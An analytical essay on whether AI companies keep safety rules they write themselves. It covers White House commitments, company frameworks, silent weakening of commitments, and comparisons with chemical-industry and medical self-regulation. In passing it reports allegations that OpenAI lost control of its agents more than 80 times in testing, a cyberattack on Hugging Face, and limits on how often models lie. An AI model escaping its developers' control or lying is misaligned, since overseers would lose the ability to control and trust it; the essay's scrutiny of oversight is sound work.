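The most convincing comparison would assign authors to subjects at random. A regulator could choose one narrow subject, such as testing a new model's hacking skills before release, and recruit teams of company staff and teams of outsiders willing to write a rule on any of several subjects. A lottery would decide each team's subject. Teams would have a month to write and would not see each other's drafts, so none could borrow from or respond to another.

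The drafts would need consequences, since company staff could otherwise write a severe rule without risk to their employers. The regulator could promise to publish one randomly chosen draft on each subject as its official proposal. Companies and campaigners would agree on the scoring criteria before the work began. Scorers would then judge breadth, specificity and discretion separately, without knowing who had written each draft. Accountants would estimate what each rule would cost several different companies.

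A third set of teams, made up of outsiders with the same access to unreleased models as company staff, would help to explain any gap. If their rules were as lenient as the companies', the other outsiders were probably strict because they knew too little. If their rules were still strict, the companies' interests would be the likelier explanation.

As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 drafts to detect a gap of one standard deviation, the size of the gap in breadth that Schiff and colleagues found. Detecting a gap half as large would take about 64 drafts per group. Three groups of 16 make 48 teams for each subject. With four people per team, each paid $20,000 for the month, wages would total about $3.8 million per subject.

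## Whose rules are adopted and followed

A company can adopt a rule and change its procedures to match without changing what it does. For example, a developer might sign a promise to test every new model for hacking skills, hire testers and add the tests to its release schedule, but then release a model before the testers finish because a rival is about to launch. Someone who only counted signatures or checked for a testing procedure would call the rule a success. They would have to check what the company did to notice the problem.

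Research on AI practices inside companies is mostly about procedure. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on issues such as the fairness, privacy and safety of AI. Their work has become more routine since 2019, and companies use more guidelines and toolkits, but staff often lack training and organisational support. Researchers relied on interviews in 106 of the studies and ran controlled experiments in only two. The studies therefore give fairly clear evidence that companies have built procedures, but much weaker evidence that these procedures have changed the companies' products.

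A company may keep a rule perfectly without changing what it does. Suppose it already tests its models twice a year and writes a rule requiring two tests. Campaigners persuade a similar company to promise four tests, and it manages three. The second company has broken its promise, but it tests 50 per cent more than it used to. Companies will tend to keep their own rules more often simply because they can choose rules they already follow. The argument that people keep rules they regard as theirs therefore needs evidence that such rules change what companies do, not just that companies comply with them.

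### Rules without enforcement

Most early AI rules assigned nobody to check compliance. Researchers at Arizona State University collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI issued between 2001 and 2019, about 90 per cent of them from 2017 onwards. According to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, governments issued 36 per cent of the programmes. Alliances of governments, companies and non-profits issued 21 per cent, and alliances of non-profits and companies issued 12 per cent.

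Only about 30 per cent of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, and some 440 mentioned none. Even the 30 per cent is a generous count, since an internal committee or a set of indicators qualified. Governments share the fault with companies. They issued more than a third of the programmes, so some of theirs must have been among those that mentioned no mechanism.

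### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following July. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws, to share information about risks, to protect model weights from theft and to publish their models' limitations. The White House published the text after talks with the companies, so the commitments had no single author.

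In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, giving a point only if the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The whole team then settled any disagreements. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

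| Companies | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. Membership may have helped, because the Forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. But the members also include the richest developers, and some of the commitments make little sense for companies that mostly use other people's models. The scoring also favours companies that publish a lot.

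The July signatories presumably had more say over the wording than the September ones, who accepted nearly the same text. The July group's higher average is what one would expect if companies keep rules they helped to write. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, was the exception, scoring 37 per cent, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, especially one that had lost its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, but its score suggests that being a large frontier developer may matter more than having had a say over the wording.

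Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company might reasonably keep its defences secret, so the average reflects disclosure more than security. But each indicator was publicly met by at least one company, which makes disclosing nothing harder to defend.

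The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they had strong commercial reasons to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, a commitment with less commercial appeal.

#### Scoring a vague promise

The companies promised to work on "protecting children". Meta got the point for this commitment because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company acted against it elsewhere. They had little choice, because the commitment had no criteria for judging whether a company had kept it.

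The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76 per cent. That is only about halfway between full agreement and the roughly 50 per cent expected if both had answered by coin toss. If the team had resolved all 117 disputed judgements in the companies' favour, the average would have been 24 points higher than if it had resolved them all against the companies. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the July and September signatories.

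Vague wording can also count against a company. The score for watermarking audio and images was 92 per cent, but half the companies got most of the points without making any models that produced either. Elsewhere in the scoring, a company that did useful work but didn't describe it in the expected terms got no points.

### Have companies kept their safety frameworks?

Safety frameworks are a more direct test, because each company wrote its own. The clearest apparent breach involves xAI's 50 per cent limit for lying on the MASK test. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI published that limit and a week later released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

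Whether Google followed its own rule depends on what counts as a new model. Its framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and then that it had run additional ones. Gallagher suspects that the update used an unannounced model, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. If Google did run the extra tests, it may have followed its rule without giving outsiders any way to check.

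OpenAI has two frameworks, and the Midas Project, the watchdog Gallagher writes for, says the company has followed the wrong one. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53, promising to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

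Companies can also feel pressure to misjudge the facts that trigger a rule. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. But if a company runs the test itself and loses money when a model fails, it is hard to tell whether the test was honest.

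The most serious accusation is now before a court. The California Attorney General's Office announced in November that it was suing OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has yet to rule on these allegations. The state sued under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so a company's safety promises may expose it to legal action even where SB 53's fines are too small to matter to it.

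A watchdog looks for breaches, so its cases don't show what share of promises companies keep. Few others can work that out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of compliance remain limited and that no standardised external audits exist. Stelling and colleagues add that many commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. The cases do show that a company can write a rule and still find a reason not to apply it when a release is at stake.

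### Codes for professionals

A code of ethics is meant to influence the person doing the work rather than the company. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in a randomised experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers who had at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. About half read only that the company had strong ethical standards, and the rest saw a summary of the ACM code with a link to the full text.

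Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, several based on questions that programmers had posted online. One resembled the scandal in which Volkswagen used software to cheat on emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals.

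With about fifty professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points on a single question. Participants also knew their choices would have no consequences, and reading a code once is different from working under it for years. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present. So the experiment is reasonable evidence that simply showing developers a code does not have a large effect, but not that training or discipline based on one would be ineffective.

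None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would write the cheating software. A vivid example of a company paying billions for its engineers' choices could plausibly influence behaviour more than a list of principles. But the experiment did not randomise who had heard of the scandal, and the students who had may already have been more conscientious.

Medicine has had codes of ethics for much longer than AI. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, explained why AI could not just copy medicine's codes. A doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest, whereas an AI developer answers mainly to an employer, and the people a system affects may not be that employer's customers. Doctors also have a long tradition of shared norms and tested ways of turning them into decisions, such as ethics committees. A doctor who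 seriously breaks the rules can lose their licence and be sued for malpractice.

Programmers don't need a licence, so a member expelled by the ACM can go on writing software. Only 51 of the 105 professionals in the experiment were familiar with the ACM. A doctor can tell a hospital manager that obeying an order would put their licence at risk, but an AI developer has no licence to cite and may lose their job for refusing. Doctors largely drafted their own code of ethics, as computing insiders did, so the difference lies in the duties and penalties attached to each code.

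### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry is the best-studied case of companies writing rules and enforcing them gently. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the industry fell, and in 1989 its main trade association created Responsible Care, with ten principles and more than 100 management practices. All members had to adopt it, but they set their own targets, assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for poor results.

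King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used a federal register of toxic emissions to study about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. They found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members.

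The dirtier companies may have joined because they had the most to gain from looking respectable. Economists call this adverse selection, as when people most likely to fall ill are the keenest to buy health insurance. It makes the programme hard to evaluate, because members may have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to membership.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found a way to reduce this problem. A company might join Responsible Care because it is under pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. They used cases like this to compare member plants with similar non-members, across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership did not reduce pollution on average. In several versions of the analysis, member plants became 7 to 9 per cent more polluting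 relative to the others, measured by toxic air emissions per employee. The average plant was improving by about 6 per cent a year, so this increase was roughly equal to a year's improvement.

The method assumes that what a company learns at one plant does not help it clean up another, and employee numbers are only a rough guide to a plant's output. But neither of two studies using different methods found the benefit the programme promised.

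Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. In a 2013 study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that it had reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two thirds. An explosion destroys a chemical company's equipment and brings it bad publicity, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. AI companies might likewise follow their own rules on disasters that would hurt them and neglect those on harms to other people.

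### Expulsion and inspection

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that a trade association struggles without penalties because its members share a reputation, so each is tempted to let the others make the effort. According to Jennifer Nash, associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. A bad company also benefits most from a good reputation in those industries.

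In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared programmes run by four American trade associations, in industries including chemicals, textiles and forest products. They found that programmes without explicit sanctions were at risk of attracting the dirtier companies, and that a credible threat of expulsion helped prevent this. Four programmes are too few to rule out the possibility that other differences between the industries explain the result. The finding is still plausible, because a company that intends to ignore a rule has less reason to join if it might be publicly expelled.

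A government can supply the pressure instead. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had told the Environmental Protection Agency that they would find and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel reported that these plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had a poor record.

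They also found that plants followed through more often when they had volunteered without an explicit threat of sanctions, which complicates the case for penalties. A direct threat may have led companies to focus on avoiding fines rather than acting on conscience, or the companies that volunteered without one may have been more willing to begin with. Either way, regular inspections of all companies seem to support self-policing better than warning letters to reluctant ones.

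King reached a similar conclusion from the chemical industry. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he argues that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance. The chemical association began requiring outside certification in 2002, after the years covered by both pollution studies.

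### Gatekeepers

A rule can have force without a regulator if someone controls access to something people need. Stem-cell scientists, for example, need to publish. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose members are largely such scientists, first issued guidelines on embryonic stem cells in 2006, and some journals require authors to confirm that they followed the guidelines. A researcher who ignores them may finish an experiment but have trouble publishing it.

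Medical journals have shown how quickly this can work. In 2004 a group of leading editors announced that they would stop publishing clinical trials that had not been publicly registered from the outset. Registration makes it harder for a company to hide a trial that went badly. Trials already under way had until September 2005 to register. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on the main American register rose by 73 per cent, from 13,153 to 22,714.

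Editors found it easier to get trials registered than to get them registered well. In 2009 researchers examined 323 published trials in three medical specialities and judged that fewer than half had been registered in time with their main outcome clearly stated. Editors who require registration therefore also have to check what is registered. Journals have no hold over people who never try to publish in them, such as clinics that sell unproven stem-cell injections. They have no hold over AI companies either, because those companies can announce a model on their own websites.

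Insurers and large customers could have more influence over AI companies. Suppose it costs a company $2 million a year to meet a safety standard. If its insurer charges $3 million less for meeting it, the company will adopt the standard whoever wrote it, but it probably won't for a discount of $1 million. Insurers must also be willing to cover AI risks. In late 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has little reason to check how its customer manages it.

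Customers helped spread forest certification. In 1999, after a long campaign by environmentalists, Home Depot promised to favor certified wood, which gave timber companies a commercial reason to seek certification. But customers can also give a company a reason to abandon its own rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that AI companies that had once broadly prohibited military work were now seeking it. The article covered the latest findings from the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Governments and armed forces are among the few customers large enough to enforce a safety standard, but they may have higher priorities.

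### Authorship or sanctions?

The cases fit sanctions better than authorship.

| | Little or no penalty | Penalty or gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Written mainly by those it binds | ACM code: no detectable effect on decisions. Responsible Care before 2002: no fall in pollution, but fewer accidents | Medical codes, backed by licences. Nuclear operators' standards, backed by an insurer and a regulator |
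| Written mainly by others | Toronto Declaration: big AI developers did not adopt it | Registration of clinical trials: a rapid rise, though often of poor quality |

Rules written by insiders have both succeeded and failed, and their record is mostly better where someone can penalize violations. Trial registration suggests that outsiders' rules can also spread quickly when violations are penalized. Who writes a rule probably has more effect on whether companies sign it than on whether they follow it. Companies readily published frameworks with limits they chose themselves, but they did not sign the Toronto Declaration. Authorship may also affect how workable a rule is. The chemical industry's accident record suggests that companies sometimes follow a rule without any penalty when breaking it would hurt them.

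The table can't isolate the effect of penalties, because they tend to come with other advantages. Medicine has centuries of shared norms as well as licences, and a recent accident had frightened nuclear operators. Better evidence would come from changing the penalty while the same people keep writing the rules. Responsible Care did this in 2002 by adding outside certification, so researchers could compare how members' pollution changed with how non-members' pollution changed over the same years.

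SB 53, in force since January 2026, has created a similar opportunity with AI, because it requires only large developers to follow their own frameworks. Researchers could list the specific, checkable promises each company had made by the end of 2025, and count how many it kept in the year before the law took effect and in the year after. They would have to fix the list in advance, because a company could otherwise improve its record by deleting a promise. The sample would be small, and large developers differ from small ones in other ways, but a sharp improvement only among the companies the law covers would suggest that sanctions were the cause.

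A test of whether authorship affects compliance must compare rules that have different authors but carry the same penalty. The EU comes close to allowing this, since its AI Office supervises both companies that follow the experts' code and companies that devise their own way to comply. But too few leading developers have gone their own way for a reliable comparison, and those that did chose to, so they may differ from the rest in other respects. Comparing unannounced inspections with scheduled ones might reveal more. Unannounced inspections should find many more breaches if companies follow their own rules only for fear of being caught, but about the same number if they believe in the rules.

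## Whose rules keep up with the technology

A company that is about to break one of its own rules can change the rule first. The change may be sensible if experience has shown that the rule was bad. The best-known argument for letting companies and other private authors write the rules is that they can make such changes quickly.

Legal scholars speak of a "pacing problem" when a technology affects society faster than legislators can respond. The legal scholar Gary Marchant argues in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) that soft law handles this problem better than legislation. A soft-law rule can be tried and dropped if it fails, whereas a statute may come before anyone understands the problem, or never. Around 2006, Marchant took part in discussions in which some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen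 years later, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

Governments issued more of the 634 soft-law programmes that Marchant helped to compile than any other kind of author, so soft law is fast because it skips legislative procedure, whoever writes it. Its speed is therefore not quite an argument for company rules. Marchant also concedes that guidelines work less well when following them would hurt a company's profits.

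Revision dates only partly support the claim about speed. The dates for company frameworks come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks.

| Rule | First version | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Eight, the latest in July 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | One, in April 2025; OpenAI began another in August 2026 |
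| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Three, the latest in April 2026 |
| Frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA | July 2024 to February 2025 | No new version by September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | In force from August 2024 | One set of amendments, in June 2026 |
| EU code | July 2025 | None |

Anthropic revises its policy much faster than any legislature could. But five of the twelve companies had never issued a second version of theirs, so companies can be as slow as legislatures when they are under no pressure to update.

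Speed is also weak evidence that a revision was an improvement. Suppose a developer requires four weeks of outside testing before each release and then cuts this to two. The new rule would be worded the same whether the developer had learned that testers find every serious problem in the first two weeks or simply wanted to release before a rival.

### How much of a revision companies disclose

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies, containing 710 commitments. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to do something, however weakly, from "must" to "may". Zhu recorded whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment in the next version, or moved it to another document, and which commitments were new.

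A change counts as material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn of the change.

In its April 2026 changelog, Meta reported changing its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu counts this change as announced. Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog but did not specify that it now discusses improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six, so that change is partly announced. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, but in 2025 it made this discretionary. It did not mention this in any of the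 twelve items in its changelog, so the change is silent.

Suppose a company makes 50 material changes, announcing 18, partly announcing 17 and saying nothing about the other 15. On the strict test, partly announced changes count as undisclosed, so the undisclosed share is (17 + 15) ÷ 50, or 64 per cent. On the lenient test, only the 15 unannounced changes count, so the share is 15 ÷ 50, or 30 per cent. Zhu found the same rates for the eight pairs where the company had published some account.

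| Kind of change | Number | Undisclosed, strict test | Undisclosed, lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 64% | 30% |

On the strict test, companies were clearly less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. The difference almost disappears on the lenient test. Companies were about as likely to mention the subject of a change in either direction, but they more often left out the direction when they had weakened a commitment. That could be evasive, or the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe new work. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

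The other four pairs are xAI's, and the company published no account of any of them. In June 2026 it replaced its numerical limit on how often its models may lie in the MASK test with a general promise to judge whether each risk is acceptable. One of its models had met the old limit by a single percentage point.

#### Three quarters weaker

Across all twelve pairs, companies changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or moved 230 of them, or 75 per cent. They also added 173 new commitments. Counting every new commitment as a strengthening would lower the share to 48 per cent, but that would be too generous to the companies, because a new promise to "consider" something does not make up for the loss of a promise to stop. Still, the 75 per cent figure covers only existing commitments, so it does not show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker to that extent.

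Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and laxer in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70 per cent. One exception to the pattern is Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, which strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six.

#### AI models as coders

Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding. A model made the first pass, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and a sample of the rest. The same model did three more runs, and Zhu reread the 249 entries where any run differed from the existing codes. A fresh instance recoded those entries without access to the earlier decisions, and Zhu resolved the remaining differences.

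The rereading lowered the lenient rate from 53 per cent to roughly its present 30, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how specific a changelog must be to count as mentioning a change. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Their coding matched Zhu's closely on whether a commitment had changed, but much less on whether the company had announced the change fully or only in part.

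Zhu was the only person who coded the documents, and every model came from a company in the study. Anthropic's two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes in the table. The results would be much more reliable if a second team of people coded even a hundred entries. Zhu also had no comparable figures for other industries, so nobody yet knows whether 64 per cent is unusual.

### Anthropic's third version

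Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, from version 2.2 to 3.0, is the largest and most fully explained revision in the study. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, it replaced this promise with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do. It also added a roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

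One of Anthropic's reasons was that the risk from its models was hard to measure. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

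The other reasons concerned the drawbacks of acting alone. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Anthropic also quoted the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The company could have defined its highest safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

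The ambiguous tests are new evidence, but they don't clearly favour a looser rule. Someone who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could just as well ask for more caution, and Anthropic did apply stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. Anthropic had already expected in 2023 that acting alone would be difficult. It hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it mattered, but by 2026 it had learned that they were not.

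The timing can be read either way. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, where a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". So it gave up the promise openly, before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the policy's next threshold for automated AI research. An earlier revision looks worse, because Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand in May 2025, the same month it first put that standard into effect.

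Version 3.0 still includes promises to delay development, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its rivals with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise applies if one rival is close behind and careless, which is probably when outsiders would most want a company to have a firm rule.

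Zhu found 86 material changes in the rewrite, which added 26 new commitments and altered 60 existing ones, weakening 56 of them. Anthropic explained the most important change, the loss of the pause, at length, but its account of more than 14,000 words omits 27 smaller changes. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Not all of the later changes loosened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its oversight trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

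GovAI concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow, but it worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Six weeks later, Meta replaced the wording "Do not release", though nothing suggests that Anthropic's rewrite was the reason.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI also makes some of its safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with the possibility that another developer will release a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and meets these conditions:

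- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

The reasoning is that a safeguard does less good when people can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's filters would stop 90 of 100 people who wanted help with a cyberattack. If all 90 can get that help from a rival's unprotected model, the filters prevent very little harm and still inconvenience honest users. This reasoning applies to deliberate misuse, but not to a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because a rival's careless release does not make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape from a test.

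The clause's conditions are stricter than its critics might suppose, but they could fail if several companies adopted similar clauses. Suppose company A's safeguards score 80 points, B's 60 and C's 20. B could lower its safeguards to 21 and still be more protective than C, and A could then lower its own to 22. Both A and B would have kept their promise to stay ahead of the company below them. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and each company judges for itself whether it meets that condition.

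Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI had at least listed it in the changelog, so Zhu counts it as announced. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating political persuasion as a risk under the framework, and announced that change too. It also moved AI that can speed up AI research out of a broader category on model autonomy and into its own category.

#### The rewrite of August 2026

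The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for models at Critical, its highest level of danger. OpenAI would halt further development of such a model until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, including during training. The monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed. Eleven days after the announcement,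 OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The best evidence for the companies' claim about speed is that OpenAI tightened its precautions within days, at considerable expense. No legislature could have done the same. But OpenAI had still not updated its written framework when it could no longer rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Zhu's collection from September contains no newer version, and OpenAI assessed Astra under the old one. An outsider therefore could not have used the published framework to check whether the emergency measures were sufficient.

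### The European timetable

In 2023 the European Commission asked for the AI Act's harmonised standards by 30 April 2025. None was available by February 2026, and the duties for high-risk systems were due to start that August. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing (Niestadt, 2026), lists the late standards among the main reasons, along with delays in naming national authorities.

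The law firm Cooley reports that legislators adopted the amendments on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before the original deadline. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, makers of stand-alone systems must comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Makers of systems that serve as safety components in products already under EU safety law have until 2 August 2028.

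The Commission had first suggested tying the start of the duties to the standards. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that companies with stand-alone systems would have had six months to comply once the Commission found the standards or other guidance adequate, with December 2027 as the latest possible start. This would have protected companies from having to follow a law without knowing how, but it would also have given companies on the standards committees a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that reason, but the duties could again start before the standards are ready unless the Commission writes its own specifications.

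The amendments took a little over seven months from proposal to adoption. The EU code took eleven months to draft, according to interface's *From Code to Compliance*. So legislation can be faster than soft law, at least when officials and industry both want the change and a deadline is close. The amendments loosened parts of the Act, but they also prohibit some further AI practices.

#### Reviewing the code

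The experts' text of July 2025 is still in use. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of codes of practice as appropriate, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no interval. The Commission has mentioned a review at least every two years, which would make the first due by summer 2027.

The code can be updated less often than a company framework because it leaves the details that go out of date fastest to the companies, which must reassess their own frameworks at least every twelve months. But only a revision of the code could add automated AI research to its list of compulsory risks.

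Officials can also change how companies apply the code without changing its text. In February 2026 the AI Office announced a taskforce of signatories to help apply the code coherently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The taskforce could settle practical questions much faster than redrafting would. But outsiders would need to see its conclusions, or companies could end up changing the experts' rules by reinterpreting them.

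A legal limit on the time between reviews can also lead a company to review less often. Microsoft said it had changed the timing of its reviews to align "with regulatory obligations", and the new interval is the longest that the EU code allows.

### Reasons and lists

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The EU code requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, and requires that each update be sent to the AI Office.

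These duties have some value because a company has to give a reason that critics can compare with the facts, and the AI Office has a dated copy of each version. They also make it riskier for a company to quietly replace its framework. In March 2025, before either duty existed, Meta replaced its framework with altered text under the same version number. The change narrowed coverage from models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available to only those that exceeded them.

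But a company can honestly explain why it rewrote a document without mentioning most of what it changed. Zhu found that, on the strict test, companies did not disclose 60 per cent of changes in the three pairs completed before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 67 per cent in the five completed afterwards. The rise means little with so few pairs and mostly different companies in each group, but there is no sign that the duty to justify changes has made disclosures more complete.

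Zhu therefore proposes that companies list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline, a copy with all insertions and deletions marked, would meet part of this proposal with almost no effort. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0.

Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 shows how useful redlines are. Anthropic described the revision as two clarifications that did not significantly change the policy, plus minor style edits. Zhu found four weakened commitments and one addition. The redline marked all five changes, but Anthropic's written accounts did not fully identify two of them. Readers may agree with Anthropic that none of the changes mattered much, but the redline lets them judge for themselves. However, a redline does not show which edits are important or whether they strengthen or weaken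 the policy, so a long revision also needs a list of changes.

Companies could object that a list would discourage useful revisions, because campaigners would count every weakened promise and ignore the reasons. A company might then keep an obsolete test rather than announce that it had dropped it. This worry seems fair, and the best answer is to put the reason beside each item. Without a list, outsiders would do the comparison themselves, as Zhu did, and publish the count without the company's reasons.

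### A record of good adaptation

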